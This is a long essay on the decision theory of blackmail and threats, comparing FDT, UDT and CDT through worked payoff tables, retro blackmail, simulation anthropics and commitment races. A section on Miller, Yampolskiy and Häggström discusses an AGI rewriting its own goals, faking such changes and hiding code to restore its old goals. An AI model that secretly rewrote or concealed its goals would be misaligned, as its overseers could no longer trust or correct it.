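Two of the four combinations are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, the agent always refuses and the researcher threatens only payers, so she makes no threat and nobody loses anything. An agent that switched to paying would lose $100 million, and a researcher who switched to threatening everyone would lose $150 million. In the other equilibrium, the agent always pays and the researcher threatens everyone. The agent would lose more by refusing, and the researcher already earns as much as she can.

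When supporters of FDT and UDT recommend refusing, they have in mind the combination without threats. The table alone does not show that two rational players would reach it.

It does show that blanket threats are a poor choice for a researcher unless they make the agent more likely to pay. She earns $100 million from an agent who pays, whether or not she is selective, and being selective saves her $150 million if the agent unexpectedly refuses.

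A threatener can make the agent pay if she binds herself to the threat before the agent has settled on a policy and the agent finds out. The agent must then choose between losing $100 million and $150 million, so it pays. If the agent settles on refusing before she binds herself, and she finds out, she does better to leave it alone. Each side therefore wants to fix its policy early and let the other adapt.

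*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on the economist's book, illustrates this with two people who have to meet before they can share a prize. One of them has a radio that can transmit but not receive. She waits on a hill, and because she cannot hear any objection, the other has to hike for two days to reach her. He later learns that she broke the radio on purpose.

### Paying only the stubborn

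The condition for refusing takes the share of unresponsive threateners as given. An agent that accepts this condition will want to tell the two kinds of threatener apart, because refusing deters only responsive threateners. This suggests a third policy of paying only unresponsive threateners.

The third policy never does worse than the other two against a researcher whose policy is already fixed. With it, the agent loses nothing to a researcher who threatens only payers, and loses $100 million instead of $150 million to one who threatens everyone. The result is different if the researcher chooses her policy after learning the agent's.

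| Agent's policy | She earns by threatening only payers | She earns by threatening everyone | Her better policy | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | –150 | Threaten only payers | 0 |
| Always pay | +100 | +100 | Either | –100 |
| Pay only unresponsive threateners | 0 | +100 | Threaten everyone | –100 |

The researcher earns nothing against this third policy while she is selective, but $100 million once she makes herself stubborn. The agent then pays as much as if it always paid. Only this policy, of the three, gives her a positive reason to stop caring how targets will respond.

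In practice, her decision would depend on the mix of targets she expects to meet. Suppose that of 100 agents, 10 always refuse, 30 pay only unresponsive threateners and 60 always pay. If she is selective, she collects $6 billion from the 60. If she threatens everyone, she collects $9 billion from 90 agents and loses $1.5 billion on the 10 refusals, for a net $7.5 billion. If instead 25 agents always refuse and 15 pay only unresponsive threateners, threatening everyone earns her only $3.75 billion, so she does better to stay selective.

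In general, a threatener gains from becoming unresponsive if agents that pay only unresponsive threateners outnumber agents that always refuse by more than three to two. The more accommodating agents thus benefit from the refusers' deterrent effect without ever facing a crash themselves.

### Stubbornness acquired for profit

Defenders of refusing reply that if a threatener made herself stubborn because she expected stubborn people to be paid, she is still responding to the target's policy, and the target should treat her as responsive. The device that Alice connected to her button will not react to anything Bob does, but Alice chose to install it, and she might not have done so if Bob's policy were to refuse to pay people with such devices. Bob should still get out of the way of a landslide, since nobody started it in the hope that he would move.

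Suppose an agent might face any of 100 researchers. Thirty would release the virus if they weren't paid, whatever the agent's policy was, perhaps because they hate the agent. The other 70 would bind themselves to do the same only if the agent's policy was to pay researchers who had bound themselves. If the agent pays, all 100 threaten it, and it loses $100 million each time. If it refuses, only the 30 threaten it, and its average loss over the 100 is $45 million. Refusing is better as long as researchers who would be stubborn under either policy make up less than two thirds of the total. This is the earlier D/H condition with a stricter definition of an unresponsive threatener, who must now be someone who would be just as stubborn if stubbornness never brought in any money.

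The target can't see how the threatener became stubborn, so it has to guess. One clue is whether she would benefit from the harm itself. A researcher who hates the agent might crash the market for the satisfaction of it, but one who wants only money is unlikely to have been born stubborn. Another clue is her record. If she has kept threatening people who were well known to refuse, she probably isn't choosing her victims by their policies.

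These clues are weak because a threatener who made herself stubborn for profit would want to hide it. She can also act through an intermediary. Schelling's example, in the same essay, is a firm that gives its unpaid bills to a collection agency and so cannot hear its debtors' pleas. The collector has no authority to let a debtor off. The debtor's policy might have affected the firm's decision to hire the agency, but he may know nothing about how the firm made that decision.

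Sometimes threateners ignore the target's policy without having decided to. Suppose several gangs send the same demand to everyone out of laziness, and gangs whose victims refuse soon go out of business. The surviving gangs exist because enough people paid, and a single target's refusal hardly affects them. Under FDT, the target's policy matters more only if many other targets decide for the same reasons, and a person usually has little evidence about whether they do.

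A threatener may also commit to carrying out her threat because she wrongly expects the target to pay. If the target treats her as responsive to its policy and refuses, it suffers the full harm, as it does in a false alarm.

### Rocks

Yudkowsky doubts that a rational agent needs to distinguish between kinds of threateners. In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, which behaves the same way whatever anyone threatens, because behaving like a rock is easy. His example takes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that the two identical programs played, and adds a third option called Nuke, which gives both players –100 if either chooses it.

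A threatener can now demand that the other player cooperate while she defects, and promise to press Nuke otherwise. With the scores used earlier for the two programs, she gets 3 and the other player gets 0 if the other player gives in. Against a rock that always defects, she gets 1 if she also defects and –100 if she presses Nuke. So she would make the threat only because she expected the other player to give in. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, such as a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats."

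An older essay, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, presents the same threat as a complete policy. A Baron responds to a Countess's move by defecting if she cooperates and using the bomb if she does anything else. This policy, called "nuclear blackmail", wins the game for the Baron if the Countess picks her best reply to it, but if she defects regardless, they both get the bomb.

Yudkowsky allows one case in which a rational agent might do worse than a rock, when it faces someone who specifically wants to punish certain ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do so. The 2025 post replies with a threatener who punishes the rocks themselves, for purely practical reasons. He nukes rocks so that nobody can escape him by turning into one, and he accepts nuking an occasional rock to keep his other victims convinced that they should surrender. He has in effect become a rock that always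 attacks, and the post questions whether a rational agent would really let both of them be destroyed instead of giving in.

How well this plan works depends on the stakes. With the scores above, the threatener gains 2 whenever someone surrenders who would otherwise have defected, and loses 101 whenever he nukes a rock. He profits only if fewer than about one player in 50 is a rock. In the virus case, a researcher who threatens everyone gains $100 million from each payment and loses $150 million from each refusal, so she profits if fewer than 40% of agents refuse. Yudkowsky's example makes stubborn threats look unusually foolish because the threatener loses so much by using the bomb.

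The reply also relies on other victims hearing about the nuked rocks. Even if the target has no reputation to protect, the threatener may have one, and it can be worth more to her than what she loses on a single refuser.

Yudkowsky has himself given a reason why threateners might threaten refusers. In comments printed in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* (2024), he says that making threats can be sensible when the other side is bad at decision theory. If most targets are bad at it, a threatener who cannot tell them apart will threaten the good ones too. He also says that nobody has yet derived these recommendations from first principles in logical decision theory, his name for the family that includes FDT and UDT, though he thinks someone ought to be able to prove them one day.

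The same comments include a test for threats, in which the target asks whether the other side would have any reason to do the harm if the target were a rock. Yudkowsky applies it to voters who back the candidate they like less in order to punish the one they prefer. They would have no reason to do this if their preferred candidate never responded to it, so he considers it a threat. The test is harder to apply to the man who nukes rocks, because he has a reason to harm a rock, but that reason comes from how his other victims behave.

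### Two sides with the same argument

A target can reason that if it refuses no matter what, the threatener does best to leave it alone. The threatener can likewise reason that if she threatens no matter what, the target does best to pay. Each argument works only if the other side adapts.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against the view that smart agents could end such conflicts by committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones. The plan works if the other agent chooses its policy in response. But an agent that commits this way refuses to respond to the other's policy to avoid being exploited, and the other agent may refuse for the same reason.

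DiGiovanni argues that being updateless does not remove the problem. It saves an agent from careless commitments, since the agent can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But if two updateless agents each avoid acting on what they know of the other's demand, they are back in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first table has the same structure, and both sides holding firm corresponds to the crash.

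A commenter on the decision theorist Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) follows the reasoning further, using a program called HawkBot that never yields. If other players yield to HawkBot, a player will want to become HawkBot. So a player should not yield to HawkBot, or everyone else will become HawkBot too. But a player who never yields is a HawkBot, and two HawkBots get the worst result when they meet.

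The figures from the virus case show how each side's choice depends on what it expects. Let s be the share of researchers who, in the agent's opinion, will threaten it even if it always refuses. The agent expects the rest to threaten it only if it would pay. Let r be the share of agents that, in the researcher's opinion, will refuse even someone who has irrevocably bound herself. She expects the rest to pay her if she is bound and to refuse otherwise. In millions of dollars:

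```
the agent should refuse if:          s × 150  <  100                    (s below 66.7%)
the researcher should hold firm if:  (1 – r) × 100 – r × 150  >  0      (r below 40%)
```

The outcome depends on both opinions.

| Agent's opinion of researchers | Researcher's opinion of agents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under two thirds hold firm | Over 40% hold firm | She makes no threat |
| Under two thirds hold firm | Under 40% hold firm | The market crashes and each loses $150 million |
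| Over two thirds hold firm | Under 40% hold firm | The agent pays $100 million |
| Over two thirds hold firm | Over 40% hold firm | She makes no threat |

Suppose the agent thinks that 30% of researchers will hold firm. It expects to lose $45 million on average by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it refuses. The researcher thinks that 20% of agents will hold firm, so she expects to gain $50 million on average by binding herself. Neither has reasoned badly, and both estimates may be sensible given what each of them knew, but together their choices crash the market. In mechanical blackmail, where the demand is a thousandth of the harm, either side gains on average by holding firm only if the chance that the other will also hold firm is below about one in 1,000.

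Soares and Fallenstein avoid this outcome by describing the researcher as very risk-averse, which makes her the driver who swerves. This assumption is reasonable for many blackmailers, who would rather find an easier victim than ruin themselves, but the agent's decision theory does not make it true.

Some differences between threateners and targets may favour refusal in the real world. Making a threat usually takes effort, while deciding in advance to refuse one takes none. DiGiovanni thinks extreme demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair split, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He objects when people treat this as guaranteed by the theory.

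He gives two reasons for doubting that capable agents would all settle on the same way of bargaining. First, agents that share a decision theory may still model a problem differently or attend to different evidence, which weakens the link between their decisions. Second, no way of bargaining is most effective in general, because what works depends on whom an agent meets. Agents that grew up among pushovers would learn different lessons from those that grew up among refusers.

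### Why the target's prior matters

The share s in these calculations is part of the agent's prior, the beliefs it holds before any threat arrives. Under UDT, the agent ranks policies by this prior, so two agents that both follow the theory correctly will respond to the same researcher in opposite ways if one has a prior of 30% and the other 80%.

Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, generalizes this into an objection. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they can exploit this dependence. Ignoring what it learns prevents such manipulation but risks conflict with someone equally firm. Soto denies that any rule could tell an agent which to choose regardless of its beliefs.

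Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness does not mean fearing information. He argued that an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it reacts to news the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which news should change the agent's behaviour.

Blackmail shows why that decision is difficult. Suppose an agent with a prior of 30% learns that researchers have been releasing viruses against agents that always refuse. A policy of paying after enough such cases would save it from many crashes if the researchers really are unresponsive. But researchers who knew of the policy could attack a few refusers to trigger it, as the threatener who nukes rocks does. An agent that ignores the evidence can't be exploited in this way, but if its prior was wrong, it will keep suffering crashes indefinitely. How much evidence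 an agent should require before paying depends on its prior for each kind of researcher.

Another commenter suggested a compromise in which agents stay updateless about what they observe but update on what they calculate. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and races to commit before thinking would end sensibly. Soto doubts that every agent would accept this rule, because someone who expected the others to follow it might gain by breaking it, so agreeing on the rule is another game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

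One participant in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* argues that including an agent's own ignorance in its prior helps protect it, but that the prior has to end somewhere, probably long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever. When someone first thinks of a new way to become stubborn, most targets will have no opinion about how common it is.

Soto describes Yudkowsky as confident that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to coordinate anyway. Soto replies that some tasks get harder as the players get better. For example, improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent agents could find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto does not know which ability would grow faster, and neither side has a proof.

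### Threateners who set the price

The researcher's demand has so far stayed at $100 million, but she could change it to suit the agent's prior. An agent that thinks 30% of researchers will threaten refusers expects to lose $45 million by refusing. It will refuse to pay $100 million, but it will pay $44 million if it takes the demand as given and compares the two costs. More generally, a threatener can demand any amount just below the target's expected loss from refusing.

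| Agent's estimate of the share who threaten refusers | Expected loss from refusing | Highest demand it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | Nothing |
| 10% | $15 million | Just under $15 million |
| 30% | $45 million | Just under $45 million |
| 90% | $135 million | Just under $135 million |

The same arithmetic lets a blackmailer profit from a known false alarm rate, but she has more control over her reputation for stubbornness. The larger the share of researchers the agent believes to be stubborn, the more all of them can charge. DiGiovanni describes the extreme case, in which a bargainer commits to demanding almost everything the other side would lose by fighting, here just under $150 million.

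A smaller demand also makes it riskier for her to hold firm, because each payment covers less of the loss from a crash. If she demands $100 million, she breaks even on average when 40% of agents refuse, but if she demands $44 million, she breaks even when about 23% refuse.

The agent can try to set the price too. Suppose it adopts a policy of never paying more than $1 million, and the researcher knows this. If she lowers her demand to match, the agent loses $1 million instead of $44 million, but if she has bound herself to insist on $44 million, the market crashes. The two are then playing Chicken over the amount. Instead of a fixed limit, Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that making the demand brings no profit. For a demand of $100 million, that means refusing slightly more than 40% of the time.

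The researcher also has to guess the agent's prior before she names a price. If she asks for $44 million from an agent that puts the share of stubborn researchers at 20%, the agent refuses, because it expects to lose only $30 million by refusing. A researcher who can still back down loses only the effort of asking. One who bound herself before naming the price loses $150 million, which she could have avoided by asking for $29 million.

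## What causal decision theory recommends before the threat arrives

A target who follows CDT will also want to commit to refusing, if he can do so before the threatener gathers the information she will use to predict him.

### Before and after the letter

Suppose that the target in mechanical blackmail has a month before the blackmailer starts to study him. He can hire a trustee who will control his money and never release any of it to a blackmailer, and the blackmailer will find out if he hires one. Her false alarm rate is again 0.09%. Hiring the trustee would cause her to predict a refusal and reduce his expected loss from $1,000 to $900, so a follower of CDT would pay up to $100 to hire the trustee. At a false alarm rate of 0.11%, he would not hire one. An FDT agent compares the same sums, so at this stage the two theories agree on when refusing is the better policy.

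Once the letter has arrived, hiring a trustee can no longer affect whether the blackmailer sends it, so a follower of CDT pays the $1,000. If he had already hired one, he would pay almost $999,000 to be rid of the trustee. An agent that follows FDT refuses at either stage without a trustee. The theories therefore give different results mainly for targets who had no warning or no way to bind themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because precommitting takes foresight and can be expensive.

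Under CDT, binding oneself to refuse works only while it can still change the information that the blackmailer will use, and that may stop being possible before the letter arrives. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. The agent cannot change her genes, so if she follows CDT, she sees no point in committing to one box, however early in life she hears about the game.

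Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT's advice changes over time in the game between two identical programs, even though the programs' goals stay the same. A program that follows CDT can modify itself before someone copies it, and both copies can modify themselves afterwards. Before the copying, it would change itself to cooperate, because this causes its copy to cooperate as well, and each then scores 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it would leave itself alone and defect, because it treats the other program's choice as independent of its own.

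An agent following CDT would generally want to replace its way of deciding with one that carries out the plan that looks best now. The new version would refuse blackmailers who study it from now on but still pay those who rely on older information. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some defenders of CDT, including the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

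Whether it is worthwhile to bind oneself against a threat that nobody has yet made also depends on whom one will meet. Schwarz illustrates this with "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but those who had committed to taking one box in the ordinary game leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. The equivalent for blackmail would be a benefactor who gives $1,000,000 to people she expects to give in to blackmailers. Since hiring the trustee saves only $100 on average, it would be a mistake if the target's chance of meeting this benefactor were more than one ten-thousandth of the chance of meeting the blackmailer. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people constantly offer trust on the basis of someone's character, while demons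 who punish good character are rare. That is probably true of blackmail too, but it is an empirical claim rather than a claim about decision theory.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to show that an agent following CDT may refuse to protect itself even when it has a warning and a remedy. The events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the original source code of the trading agent.
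2. The agent learns of this and has an opportunity to install a patch that would make it refuse her demand.
3. The researcher uses the original code to work out whether the agent would install the patch and whether it would pay.
4. She releases the virus only if she is confident of payment.

As before, she demands $100 million, and a crash costs each of them $150 million. The agent knows that she will take into account its opportunity to patch itself.

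An agent following CDT treats the decision of the researcher's model as a fixed fact that it doesn't know. The model may install the patch or decline it, which gives four cases.

| | Agent installs the patch | Agent declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Model installs the patch | No virus, loses nothing | No virus, loses nothing |
| Model declines the patch | Virus, refuses, loses $150 million | Virus, pays, loses $100 million |

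If the model installs the patch, the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the model declines, the agent is $50 million better off declining too. Declining is never worse and may be better, so the agent declines.

This explains why Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent in this position might pay $49 million to prevent the patch. If the agent is certain that the model would decline, it expects the patch to cost $50 million, so paying $49 million to avoid it looks like a gain of $1 million. If it thought the model only 80% likely to decline, it would pay up to $40 million. The agent can consistently be certain, since the model runs the same code and the agent itself declines.

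Suppose a technician is about to install the patch, the agent can pay him to stop, and the researcher foresees all this. She predicts that the agent will pay the technician and then pay her, so she releases the virus. The agent loses $149 million in total. If its code had led it to accept the patch, it would have lost nothing.

Under FDT, only two of the four cases are possible, because the agent and the model give the same answer. The agent loses nothing if that answer is to install the patch, and $100 million if it is to decline. Installing the patch is therefore worth up to $100 million, although an agent that already followed FDT would refuse the researcher without one.

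CDT would be right to reject some patches. Suppose that the technician installs a patch that makes the agent refuse to pay, without asking the agent, and that the researcher cannot foresee this from the original code. She expects payment and releases the virus, and the patched agent refuses and loses $150 million. An FDT agent that would otherwise pay would not want this patch either, because the researcher's forecast does not depend on the technician's decision. The theories disagree only about a patch that the agent's own procedure would choose.

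An earlier warning would not help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would decline the patch even before the researcher obtained the code, since the code the researcher will use was already settled when the agent first ran. Any theory the agent later adopted on CDT's advice would have the same weakness. By CDT's reasoning, the designer is the last person who can fix it, because the designer's choices cause the original code to be what it is.

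### What each of the two ideas contributes

Retro blackmail separates the effects of policy selection and logical counterfactuals. CDT with policy selection alone still pays a researcher who uses old code. Soares and Fallenstein do not discuss the reverse combination, an agent that uses logical counterfactuals but chooses single acts based on what it has observed, but its behaviour follows from their definitions. If it sees that the virus is out, it takes that as given and pays. But when it has the chance to install a patch, it has not yet seen a virus, and it reasons that if it installs the patch, the researcher's model of it will too.

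| How the agent decides | Researcher has yet to read the code | Researcher uses the original code, no patch available | Researcher uses the original code, patch available |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, one act at a time | Pays | Pays | Declines the patch and pays |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses | Pays | Declines the patch and pays |
| Logical counterfactuals, one act at a time | Pays | Pays | Installs the patch and refuses |
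| Both ideas together | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses with or without the patch |

### The target who might be a simulation

The $49 million figure assumes the agent is sure it is not a simulation the researcher is running to make her forecast. If it might be one, it has a reason to refuse even under CDT.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea can make CDT agree with the policy that looks best in advance. They start with Newcomb's problem. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000. Even CDT then favors taking one box, by $499,500 on average.

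In the blackmail case, the chance that the target is a simulation depends on whether he would pay. Cooper and colleagues mostly use a rule called Generalised Thirding, under which an agent divides its belief between the positions it might be in, in proportion to how many versions of itself it expects in each. Suppose the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail simulates the target once, makes no mistakes, and threatens him if the simulation pays. If the target would pay, both he and his simulation see a letter, so someone reading one is equally likely to be either. If he would refuse, only the simulation sees a letter, so anyone reading one must be the simulation.

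A follower of CDT then asks whether to depart from what he expects to do, assuming the other version of him behaves as expected. The figures below come from applying Cooper and colleagues' method to mechanical blackmail, for a target whose simulation cares about the real person's money.

| What he expects to do | Chance that he is the simulation | Expected loss if he pays | Expected loss if he refuses |
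|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50% | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse | 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The $1,000,000 arises because, if the target expects to refuse but pays in the simulation, the blackmailer will start her program, and the real target will then refuse and suffer the harm. So the target does best to do whatever he expects to do, whether that is refusing or paying. Both policies pass a causal version of Jeffrey's ratification test, which makes them "ratifiable" in Cooper and colleagues' terms, so CDT permits refusing but does not require it.

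A third policy, paying at random 50.05% of the time, also passes. A target with this policy finds paying and refusing equally good. He loses about $250,000 on average, more than with any other probability of paying, because he often pays in the simulation and then refuses in reality.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. This extends a result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 for exact copies. But inferior policies can be ratifiable too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a bank robber can cooperate with her twin sister or testify against her. Her ratifiable policies are never to cooperate, to cooperate about 36% of the time, and to cooperate about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best of all her options and the 36% policy is the worst.

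Whether paying is ratifiable depends on the size of the demand. With one simulation, someone who expects to pay has a 50% chance of suffering the harm if he refuses, so he keeps to his plan only if the demand is at most half the harm. In counterfactual blackmail, the demand is two thirds of the harm, so paying isn't ratifiable.

The possibility of being a simulation also reverses the result of retro blackmail. Suppose an agent deciding whether to install the patch thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and expects the other version to decline. If it is the simulation, installing the patch prevents the virus from being released. If it is the original, installing the patch costs it $150 million. The expected loss is $75 million if it installs the patch and $100 million if it declines, so it installs the patch. With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, it would decline.

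Other results depend on odd details of how the blackmailer makes her forecast. Suppose that in mechanical blackmail she runs 1,000 simulations and leaves the target alone if any of them refuses. A causal decision theorist who expects to pay thinks he is almost certainly a simulation whose refusal would prevent the threat, so he refuses. If she goes by the majority instead, a single refusal would not change her decision, so he pays. The simulations all do the same thing in both cases, which differ only in how she would respond to a disagreement that never happens.

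CDT can also be too ready to refuse when the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose she threatens 10% of the people whose simulations refuse. Refusing then costs $100,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent pays. But a CDT agent who expects to refuse will think, when he reads the letter, that there is a 91% chance he is the simulation. He expects to lose about $182,000 by refusing and $909,000 by paying, so he refuses. With these stakes, refusing stops being the better policy once she threatens 0.1% of the people whose simulations refuse, but it remains ratifiable until she threatens just over 50% of them.

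### Limits of the simulation argument

The guarantee that the best policy is ratifiable requires the predictor's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's probability of paying. Cooper and colleagues prove that without this continuity, there are problems in which no reasonable way of assigning beliefs about being a simulation leads CDT to the best policy.

Blackmailers may well act only when the probability of payment passes a threshold. The researcher in counterfactual blackmail, for example, waits until she is quite sure of payment. Suppose she can read the agent's probability of paying from its code and releases the virus if it is above 99%. If the agent is certain to pay, adding a slight chance of refusing would not deter her. An agent that expects to pay therefore gains nothing by refusing, and paying is ratifiable even when the demand is two thirds of the harm.

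The argument also requires the target to take seriously that he might be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that he might do so even if the blackmailer only thinks about him, on the view that anything that behaves exactly as he does counts as a copy of him. They would even let an agent suppose that it might be something that looks different, because otherwise twins in different coloured shoes could tell themselves apart and would lose their causal reason to cooperate. But Schwarz, in a reply to a reader of his essay on FDT, writes that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Someone this confident pays once he has the letter. A program that anyone can copy could more easily doubt that it is the real version than could a man whose blackmailer has merely known him for years.

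The argument also assumes that the simulation cares about the original. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an essay defending this route to taking one box, acknowledges that the theory may fail without that concern. It replies that a designer would want to build such concern into an agent, but this does not help a selfish human target.

### Pride and revenge

Schwarz prefers to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. He observes that FDT agents rarely face blackmail, but that the same is true of CDT agents with a vengeful streak. If he were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. He thinks evolution may have done something similar with people, and refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for the full account.

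Pride adds to the cost of paying, and a desire for revenge reduces the cost of refusing. Let S be how much the target would hate giving in, measured in the same units as the other losses. He refuses if

```
D + S  >  H
```

This means S must exceed $999,000 in mechanical blackmail. In counterfactual blackmail, S must exceed $50 million, which is only a third of the harm because the demand is large.

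A threatener who knows S can demand less. If the trading agent's pride is worth $60 million, it refuses to pay $100 million but pays any demand below $90 million. To refuse every demand, it would have to hate giving in at least as much as it feared the crash. In Schwarz's own example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, so refusing requires pride almost as strong as the fear of ruin.

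Pride that strong makes a target refuse even when paying would be better. If half of all blackmailers in mechanical blackmail threaten everyone, a proud target who refuses them all loses at least $500,000 on average, by the standards he had before he became proud. An FDT agent would see that refusal deters too few of them and would pay the $1,000. A designer could make the pride weaken when the threatener seems unresponsive, but this would give threateners a reason to seem unresponsive.

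### What it costs to change one's own goals

An agent that can modify itself might acquire pride on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider this possibility for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An agent's utility function is a complete description of what it cares about, and the orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Theorists usually expect such an agent to protect its goals. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will reject a proposal to make it want thumbtacks instead, because it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result.

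Miller and colleagues describe an exception. The agent may change its goals if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe the change. In the story that opens their paper, an AGI that makes paperclips worries that someone will threaten to destroy them. It gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in and makes sure potential blackmailers are convinced of it. This is good causal reasoning, so an agent that follows CDT could do it.

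The change has drawbacks. The agent will sometimes act badly by its old standards, as when it refuses someone who threatened it by mistake, so it would do even better if it could fake the change. Others know this and will want proof, so the agent may have to make its code easier to read. Its ability to change its goals also makes its reputation less useful, because an agent that has broken its word can rewrite itself to win back trust.

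An agent that changes itself to refuse blackmail must also avoid changing back. Before the change, it might have hidden something like a virus near its own code that would later restore its old goals, leaving it free to pay blackmailers again. To prevent this, the new version would spend resources searching for such a device. Even if it remembered planting none, it could not fully trust that memory. Other agents would also suspect a hidden device, so the change would deter them less.

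A series of changes to an agent's goals can also end in disaster, even if each is sensible when the agent makes it. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both come to value the two equally to win each other's trust. A more powerful agent that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standards, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the first agent ends up hating paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept a change only if all its earlier versions would have approved. However, this would make the agent harder to trust, since its allies want its new commitments to be independent of its old goals.

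The aversion to giving in also has to cover blackmail without covering ordinary bargaining, and Miller and colleagues doubt that the agent could easily define blackmail narrowly enough to separate the two. If the aversion covered bargaining too, two agents that each insist on 80% of $100 would both get nothing.

They also mention a change that redirects hostility without deterring it. An agent that wants paperclips of any kind could visibly come to hate green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would help it by its original standards. Similarly, a blackmailer who carried out a threat would do no damage to the agent's original goal, but the changed agent would still suffer from it and might pay to prevent it.

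These changes all work by influencing what others observe, so they come too late if the threatener has already looked. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent has no more reason to acquire pride than to install the patch, because the researcher is working from its original code. If the designer had written pride into that code, the researcher would see it and leave the agent alone.

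## Is refusing rational once the threat has been made?

Suppose the letter has arrived, and the target has neither hired a trustee nor acquired enough pride to make refusing attractive. FDT still recommends refusing if the condition for doing so holds. Most academic decision theorists who have looked at the theory think this is bad advice. They accept the arithmetic but doubt that the threats he would have received under another policy bear on how he should respond to this one.

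### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz tests the advice to refuse with a case in which a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the target if it came out. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. The target is certain that nothing similar will happen to him again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because someone who would refuse would probably never have received the threat. Schwarz asks why that matters to a man who has already been threatened, writing, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

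How often FDT recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the target should refuse a $1 demand only if this false alarm rate is below one in a million. Suppose the rate is one in ten million and 10 million people face this blackmailer. If they would all pay, they lose $10 million in total. If they would all refuse, one of them receives a letter by mistake and loses $1,000,000, and the rest lose nothing, so FDT recommends refusing. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, refusing ruins 100 people and costs $100 million, so FDT recommends paying. It also recommends paying if as few as two blackmailers in a million threaten everyone, including people who would refuse.

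A commenter on Schwarz's blog made this point in 2022 and counted it among the post's major mistakes. Schwarz replied that his example only needs some blackmailers to be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Both are right. Few people could be confident that a blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million, so an FDT agent would almost always pay if a real blackmailer demanded $1. The example is therefore useful for testing the principle, but it is little evidence of how FDT agents would usually behave.

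The commenter also suspected that the example is persuasive because the demand is only $1. Suppose the blackmailer instead wants $99,000 and threatens a harm of $100,000. FDT now recommends refusing unless refusers receive at least 99% as many threats as payers, and refusing no longer sounds insane. But once the letter has arrived, refusing still costs $1,000 more than paying. Schwarz holds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, so his reasoning favours paying here too. Someone who would pay the $1 but refuse to pay the $99,000 is either acting partly from pride or already considering how policies affect threats.

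Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, has the structure of blackmail but no blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent, then put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one and left it empty otherwise. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

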